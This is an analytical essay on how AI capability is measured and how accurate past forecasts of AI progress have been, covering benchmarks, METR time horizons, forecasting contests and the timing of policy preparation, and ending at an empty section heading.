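Unlike a success rate, "ability" has no fixed meaning. According to a sceptical argument from 2026, AI capability has no good y-axis because the available measures can rank systems but can't establish how far apart they are.

In the simplest case, a pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly scores 50% higher than one who answers four, but isn't 50% better at mathematics. Adding easy questions would narrow the ratio between their scores, and adding hard ones could widen it, without any change in either pupil's ability.

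Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and the gap between two ratings measures only the odds that one system beats the other. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A system that beats another at programming 999 times out of 1,000 may only be avoiding a small mistake that the other usually makes, so it isn't necessarily 999 times better.

A capability index, such as Epoch AI's, estimates differences in ability from scores on many benchmarks, but the result depends on the curve used to relate ability to score. With a logistic curve, a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark represents three times as much progress as a rise from 50% to 60%, while with a straight line the two rises represent equal progress. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did, so the fit doesn't show which estimate of progress is right.

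The choice of benchmarks can also change the slope of the trend. Many new tests of multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models. If those tests separate models more sharply than older tests do, steady progress would look like acceleration. METR's suite has a similar shift, from single-step tasks that take seconds to longer tasks with many steps. The acceleration in both measures might therefore come from the same kind of change in the tests, in which case the two measures aren't independent evidence of acceleration.

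Time horizons are measured in hours, which are a real unit, but a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. METR's corrected horizons are 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this odd conclusion, but it also turns the exponential trend into a straight line, like the capability index. One reason to prefer the logarithm is that the time people need for a task tends to multiply with each step in difficulty, so steady improvement in ability could produce exponential growth in the horizon. Whether AI progress is "steady" or "exponential" then depends partly on whether we plot the horizon or its logarithm.

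### Why a forecast may not need one

A forecaster can accept most of this and still predict dates. If models reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027, the date is the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or ranks. The choice of axis affects which curve looks natural to extend, but forecasters can compare curves by testing them on later results. They need a stable link between the measure and an outcome people care about.

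*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), a sceptical post about METR's measure, argues that time is a poor guide to difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. The post still accepts that a measure can be useful without describing anything fundamental, as long as it varies predictably with what we want to know. For example, Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract visual puzzles, predicts performance on many other tasks. A commenter added that a language model's loss also predicts its performance on many tasks, though nobody has derived from first principles why it should.

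The post casts doubt on such a link for the abilities that matter most, such as making scientific discoveries. It compares predicting them from benchmark scores to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict when people would reach the moon. The reply therefore answers the objection about axes but leaves open the empirical question of how much outcomes improve when scores rise.

### From accuracy to reliability

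Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks whose answers an earlier study had verified.

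Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the agent's tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agent how confident it was in its result. They combined the measurements into an overall reliability score that gave equal weight to consistency, robustness to changes, and how well the agent's confidence matched its results.

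Over 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate and broke fewer of the rules set for them. But agents still often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next, and many did worse when a request was reworded. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

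These results are weaker evidence of stagnation than they may seem, because the researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For each task, they calculate the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five gets 0.36, and so does one that succeeds on one out of five, though a user would much prefer the first. Users may therefore see fewer failures than before even if the consistency score is flat, but the remaining failures are still hard to predict, which matters most where nobody checks the work.

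Rabanser and colleagues agree that a sufficiently capable system would be reliable, since a system that never fails is perfectly consistent. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder ones. Their study covers only two benchmarks and one harness for each, so other harnesses might produce different results.

### From code to finished software

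Economists have followed the link further, from the work that AI does to the products that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier and compared what each group produced. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised. These are the estimated effects of adopting all of them:

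| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Newer tools increased output at every stage, so better AI is linked to more finished software. But most of the gain is lost before release, which the researchers attribute to the need for people to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model with one stage and equal weights, doubling the amount of code raises final output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

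Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not have removed every difference between the groups.

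A forecaster therefore can't assume that a tenfold longer horizon means ten times as much finished work. The multiplier could also change suddenly. If agents learn to review code and manage releases in addition to writing code, those steps would no longer limit output, which could then grow much faster than we would expect from past data.

### Abilities that nobody measures

Benchmarks may also give a biased picture of progress because of what they leave out. Designers can score a task automatically only if they know in advance what counts as success. Developers can then train models on similar tasks and reward them for meeting similar criteria. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls the result "benchmark bias": the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train, so they probably improve faster than the rest. Abilities that are harder to score include deciding which problem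 is worth solving, noticing that a request makes no sense, and knowing when to ask a colleague.

METR's finding that models improved at a similar pace on messier tasks is evidence against a large difference in growth rates. But a computer could score those tasks too, so they are weak evidence about work in which nobody knows beforehand what a good answer looks like. A forecast based on benchmarks is too early by a fixed amount of time if unmeasured abilities are behind by a constant factor. If they also improve more slowly, the delay grows with every doubling, and a forecaster can't estimate it until someone finds a way to measure those abilities.

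## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasts recorded before the results existed are a stricter test than most of the back-tests described so far, which relied on results the forecaster could have looked up. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered prize money for such forecasts through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Participants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

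### Steinhardt's contest

One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, so on the logit scale it had risen almost four times as much as they predicted. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. On two vision benchmarks, their forecasts were within four percentage points of the results.

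The MATH score jumped from about 7% to 50% with a single model, Google's Minerva, which came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The forecast for that day would have been slightly too high if it had fallen due a day earlier. The timing of Minerva's release doesn't explain the error in the four-year forecast, which was at least 42 points too low. Participants expected 52% by June 2025, and Minerva nearly reached that three years early. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had put a similar question to users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, and the answer on 1 January 2025 was 94.8%.

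The second round went better for some forecasters. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that accuracy on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of the range he had forecast a year earlier for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Its median for MMLU was apparently 83%, according to a comment under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models should already give about 74%.

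People inside AI companies already knew some of what forecasters missed. One participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's result months before the public did. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it run code, but the contest's rules excluded calculators. A forecaster who overlooked that rule could have predicted the model's abilities correctly and still missed by 15 points.

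### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, the 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

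| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes largely share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

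Experts may have done better than superforecasters partly because they followed the news. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt thinks they failed to anticipate Minerva, which came out around the time people were submitting these forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, whereas predicting no change works very poorly for AI benchmarks.

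### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best-documented test is a survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark results by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the outcomes with the median forecasts and with the ranges that some people gave as 80% likely to contain the result.

| Benchmark | Score first shown | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
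|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecasts missed by 10.1 points on average. Predicting no change from the scores first shown would have missed by about 40 points, and predicting no change from the higher scores that OpenAI announced for o3 during the survey would have missed by 30. The forecasters therefore anticipated most of a year's progress. Their ranges were also about as wide as they should have been.

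The same errors look worse when expressed as errors in the growth rate. Measured in logits from the scores first shown, progress was 31% slower than forecast on SWE-bench Verified, 37% faster on OSWorld and 93% faster on Cybench. Only the FrontierMath forecast came within 10%, partly by luck, because the survey pooled forecasts made before and after o3 that were wrong in opposite directions. The median was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high afterwards. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but these must be points, because AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median.)

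Part of the Cybench miss came from a wrong starting score. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Adding the growth they expected to the correct starting score gives 71%, which cuts the 20-point miss by almost half. Many respondents also wrote that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, to escape scrutiny.

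The survey's average error rose from 8.5 points to 10.1 when Epoch AI corrected its record of the best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of the benchmark's tasks in July 2025, after people had made their forecasts.

Forecasts of AI's real-world effects were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Here too, the survey gave an outdated starting figure, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. More than half of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

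By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did so.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress up to systems far more capable than people. They assessed its first nine months in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This is a rate error of 35%, and at that pace a year of the scenario's developments would take about 18 months.

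The 65% is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The graders averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average over the predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%.

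Their grade for time horizons depends on which forecast they count. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model in which AI automates coding in early 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve, which contained an error. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their first estimate was too high, so the correction counted as slow progress.

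A more favorable outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded in October that the scenario's August predictions had come true only weeks late, citing Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% score on SWE-bench Verified. Readers replied that this score relied on many parallel attempts at each task, and that the assessment compared results from two versions of OSWorld. They also pointed out that the scenario was only four months old in August, so a one-month delay was already 25% of the elapsed time.

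Lifland added that the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecast, although close to the date most of them considered most likely. A pace of 65% is therefore a larger miss for the scenario than for the authors' own forecasts. The authors lengthened their timelines during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

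### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in mid-January. She expected METR's longest 50% horizon to be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest horizon measured by then was just under five hours, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. She went a little higher in case the faster recent trend continued.

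Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that 24 hours was now implausibly low and that she expected more than 100, if anyone could still measure it. On METR's new suite, recent models reportedly reach about one work week, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If that means 40 hours, her January forecast was too low by about three months of progress, and her March revision is still about five months ahead of the result. Neither comparison is exact, because the new suite contains different tasks.

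She forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 in January to 169. If Globaia's figure of 174 is comparable, the index has already risen by a third more than she expected for the whole year.

Cotra also gave five concrete tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by December, and five harder ones about 20%. She scored them in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. AI systems had clearly managed two of the likelier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. A simple visual novel was probably within reach, a four-minute film seemed on course, and organising a child's birthday party was uncertain. Among the harder five, only a publishable mathematics paper came close. AI had settled open questions, but readers doubted that it could write up the results well enough. Nobody had yet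 had an AI organise a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but warned that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which favours AI.

Larger groups made the same mistake with time horizons. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). On 20 April 2026, when METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel began forecasting what the longest would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon is about four hours.

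The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the figure from METR's original paper. A doubling time of four months from the same starting point would have given a forecast of over six hours by December. The experts seem to have either extended the older, slower trend or cautiously allowed for the newer one slowing down.

Two forecasts from 2025, collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, show how much the wording matters. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 reached this months early at 50% success, but at 80% success even Mythos Preview reached only four hours. Ryan Greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days and a 50% horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. If the horizon was one week at Astra's release in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach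 two weeks around the start of 2027, a year earlier than he expected.

### Which way do forecasters err?

Forecasts of scores on language benchmarks were far too low in 2022, too high on some benchmarks and too low on others in 2025, and mostly too low again in 2026. The largest errors came when a single model, such as Minerva, o3 or Claude Mythos Preview, jumped ahead of the trend. People can also overreact to a jump, as they did on FrontierMath after o3. Statistical methods aren't obviously more accurate. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, by nearly the same amounts as the survey medians.

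Public predictions, by contrast, tend to overestimate progress, as did most of the claims about 2025 that *2025 in AI predictions* checked. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which was false in any meaningful sense, according to the post. But people who expect little to happen seldom announce it, so a collection of notable predictions will contain too many bold ones. Forecasting sites avoid some of this problem by putting the same questions to everyone. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found only weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred.

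Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks for 2025 but predicted only $17 billion in revenue, little more than half of the true figure. This is the opposite of the common claim that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical effects. Public concern, however, rose much less than survey respondents predicted. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks partly because they had better data to extrapolate. That would explain why the errors on revenue and public concern were larger, but not why forecasters underestimated one and overestimated the other.

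Forecasts over several years have a mixed record too. Kokotajlo wrote a five-year forecast in 2021, and one of his co-authors on *AI 2027* judged it largely correct in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. However, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. Cotra's older "bio anchors" model, which used computing power to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, did worse on one crucial number. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader under AI Futures Project's grading, she came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. That error compounds to a factor of 2.3 after one year and 65 after five.

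### How much evidence is this?

Past forecasts provide far fewer independent tests than questions. Steinhardt's contest and the Persuasion Tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and much of the surprise in both came from Minerva and GPT-4. The survey's 421 respondents all forecast the same five benchmarks in the same year. Without Cybench, their average miss would have been 6.8 points instead of 10.1. Their ranges were well judged, but fewer than two in five respondents gave one, and a single unexpected model at the end of 2025 could have put the result outside most of those ranges.

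The forecasters were not typical, either. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters of respondents said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those who expected these machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, even though their views might be expected to make them overestimate progress. The Persuasion Tournament likewise found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. We therefore can't use a good record over one year to decide whose forecast for 2035 to trust.

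More forecasts will be tested soon. The survey in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through models' accuracy at predicting events and estimated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. Its 95% interval runs from December 2025 to January 2028, a span of more than two years for a forecast made about a year ahead.

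## Are the forecasts reliable enough to plan around?

Past forecasts have often missed the growth rate by much more than 10%, but even a miss that large needn't ruin a plan. How reliable a forecast has to be depends on how long the preparation takes, how much harm comes from being early or late, and whether planners can revise the plan. A company choosing an AI coding tool hardly needs a forecast, because it can switch next month. A government that wants trained inspectors has to start years before it needs them, and it can't easily change its plan once it has started.

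### The cost of being early or late

Suppose each month of being ready too early costs a, for example in salaries for inspectors with nothing to inspect, and each month of being late costs b. Let F be the probability that the AI ability in question arrives before the readiness date. If the planner puts readiness off by a month, the delay saves a if the ability hasn't arrived yet, which has probability 1 − F. If it has arrived, which has probability F, the delay costs b. The expected cost is lowest where the two balance:

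a(1 − F) = bF, so F = a/(a + b)

The planner should therefore be ready at the a/(a + b) quantile of the arrival date, where a is the harm from each month of being ready early and b is the harm from each month of being ready late. If b is nine times a, that is the 10th percentile, the date by which there is a 10% chance that the ability has arrived.

For example, if a forecast has a median of 24 months and a 10th percentile of 12, the planner aims to be ready in 12 months. If every date in the forecast is 10% too early or too late, the best readiness date moves by only 1.2 months. A planner who prepares for the median is ready a year after the 12-month target. If the forecast follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of time), preparing for the median has 2.3 times the expected cost of preparing for month 12. Being 1.2 months late because of the 10%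 error raises the expected cost by less than 2%.

The choice of a and b matters more than a 10% error in the dates. The table uses the same forecast.

| Cost of a late month, compared with an early one | Best quantile | Ready in |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th percentile | 24 months |
| 3 times | 25th percentile | 17 months |
| 9 times | 10th percentile | 12 months |
| 19 times | 5th percentile | 10 months |
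| 99 times | 1st percentile | 7 months |

Planners have little evidence for estimating these harms. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from acting too early is spread out and hard to count, unlike the harm from acting too late, which would be vivid and easy to trace. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research projects that never began. They also warn that a planner who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution.

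Forecasters who disagree about the median date for an event can still give similar 10th percentiles. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic collected forecasts for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of a group of professional forecasters was 2033. Their 10th percentiles were 2026, 2026 and 2027. A planner for whom being late is nine times as bad as being early would use the 10th percentile, where the forecasts differ by about one year instead of five. However, early percentiles are hard to check. A good 10th-percentile date passes without the event nine times out of ten, so it takes many forecasts to find out whether someone sets such dates well.

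Some losses come all at once instead of month by month. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C/L. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to speed up within the next few years, so that six years of advances happened in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. If this acceleration would cause the loss, both groups should take a precaution that costs 5% as much as the loss, but only the experts should take one that costs 10% as much. A 10% error in either probability would change none of these decisions.

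### How long does preparation take?

In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring audits of AI companies starting in 2028, at least 17 months later. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow 19-fold in 17 months. At METR's original estimate of 196 days per doubling, they will grow sixfold. Legislators can't know what kind of system the auditors will face, so a requirement to audit whatever models a company has at the time will stay useful longer than one written around a particular ability.

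A company's models can move from one of its danger levels to the next faster than that. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026 and named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model in September, about seven months later. A 10% error in a forecast of that interval would have been three weeks. But a defence that takes a year to build would have been five months late even if work had begun on the day of the "High" rating, so preparations this slow need a forecast made before the first warning.

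Other delays slow the adoption of AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration into clinics and training. A hospital regulator therefore has more time to prepare than a cybersecurity agency, even if both follow the same benchmark trend.

Sarma and colleagues match the timing of policies to such differences. Security measures should respond to what models can do before release, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages. However, governments need years to set up retraining programmes and find money for unemployment insurance, so they have to prepare both before they know whether they'll need them.

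### Should planners trust the trend?

AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks planners should act on the trend now. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They call for an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

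Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, has a median of February 2027. The choice of method can move the date by well over a year. METR's study of Anthropic was also their biggest reason for the new forecast, but its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A speed-up of 1.1 times would leave hardly any acceleration to extrapolate.

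The team's previous forecast shows why agreement between methods can mislead. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* used three methods to estimate when AI would automate coding. One started from METR's time horizons, one from company revenue, and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. All three gave similar dates, which made the team more confident until METR's study surprised them less than three months later. The methods started from different data but used the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

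The uplift forecast is far more sensitive to its starting figure than to a 10% error in its doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and treated an uplift of 20 as the point at which coding is automated. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A 10% longer doubling time delays that by two months. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and using 4 as the August figure brings the date forward to September 2027. Using Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 delays it to spring 2030.

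Anthropic also plans for the trend to continue. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had arranged METR's study because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He promised new safety and security measures and the company's own analysis of its pace.

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks extrapolation makes long-range forecasts too cautious. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but it leaves out the tasks AI can't do yet, where he expects most of the economic gains. He reproduces a 2016 table of AI's abilities that doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

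Erdil's main example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, that 23% of those are worth automating, and that automation lowers their total cost by about 15%. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for a better version of today's language models, but not for everything that AI will be able to do in ten years.

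Erdil prefers to start from the human brain. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm, and he estimates that finding one as good would take at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP. AI developers have used at most about 10³⁰ FLOP so far. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude in between, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude. That gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he halves to 10% in case the model is wrong. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, since developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

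If preparing too late is nine times as bad as preparing too early, even a 10% chance that the forecast abilities arrive by 2030 justifies being ready by then. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which no benchmark can test. Erdil's examples support the claim that long-range extrapolations miss new abilities more strongly than they support any particular date.

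Other critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that the economy will change as fast as benchmark scores rise. Sarma and colleagues cite the essay when they note that a new hacking ability may not shift the balance between attackers and defenders, because attackers also face practical obstacles. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), despite its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness.

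There is good evidence for a gap between AI's test results and its effect on real work. Besides the studies of software releases and reliability, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, even though they believed it had sped them up. However, most software developers adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. The objection is strongest for plans about jobs and growth, and weaker for plans about AI research or cyberattacks, where a single company or criminal group can use a new ability without waiting for the rest of the economy.

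Bengio and colleagues advise planning for a range of outcomes. They present four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, and consider all of them plausible. If progress stalls, AI can still do many tasks that take people hours, but it needs a lot of help. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant. If progress continues, AI can do many digital tasks that take a person a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

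A planner can look for measures that help in every scenario, such as training government staff to evaluate AI systems. The planner still needs a probability for each scenario to choose between measures that help in only some of them. Ranges also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, with a projection that AI would complete tasks of several hours at 80% success by 2027. Three months later, Claude Mythos Preview had a result of about four hours.

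### How far apart are the dates?

The published dates range from next year to the next century, partly because they refer to different milestones. The "automated coder" in the table is an AI that a leading company would find harder to give up than its human software engineers. AI Futures Project published the first two forecasts in April 2026. The last two come from a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

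| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
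| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The last two rows are 69 years apart, although they come from the same survey. Full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work, but even for the same milestone, different wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. So subtracting 2028 from 2050 doesn't show that AI Futures and the expert panel disagree by 22 years.

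But the panel and AI Futures disagree by two decades. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. That definition is close to what AI Futures forecasts, an AI that can automate all white-collar work. AI Futures gives this a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. AI Futures assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and the panel answered before METR published its study of Anthropic, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

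Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's study. A three-year change in three months is far more than a 10% error, so anyone who adopts such a date has to expect to revise it.

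### Fixed dates, scenarios and triggers

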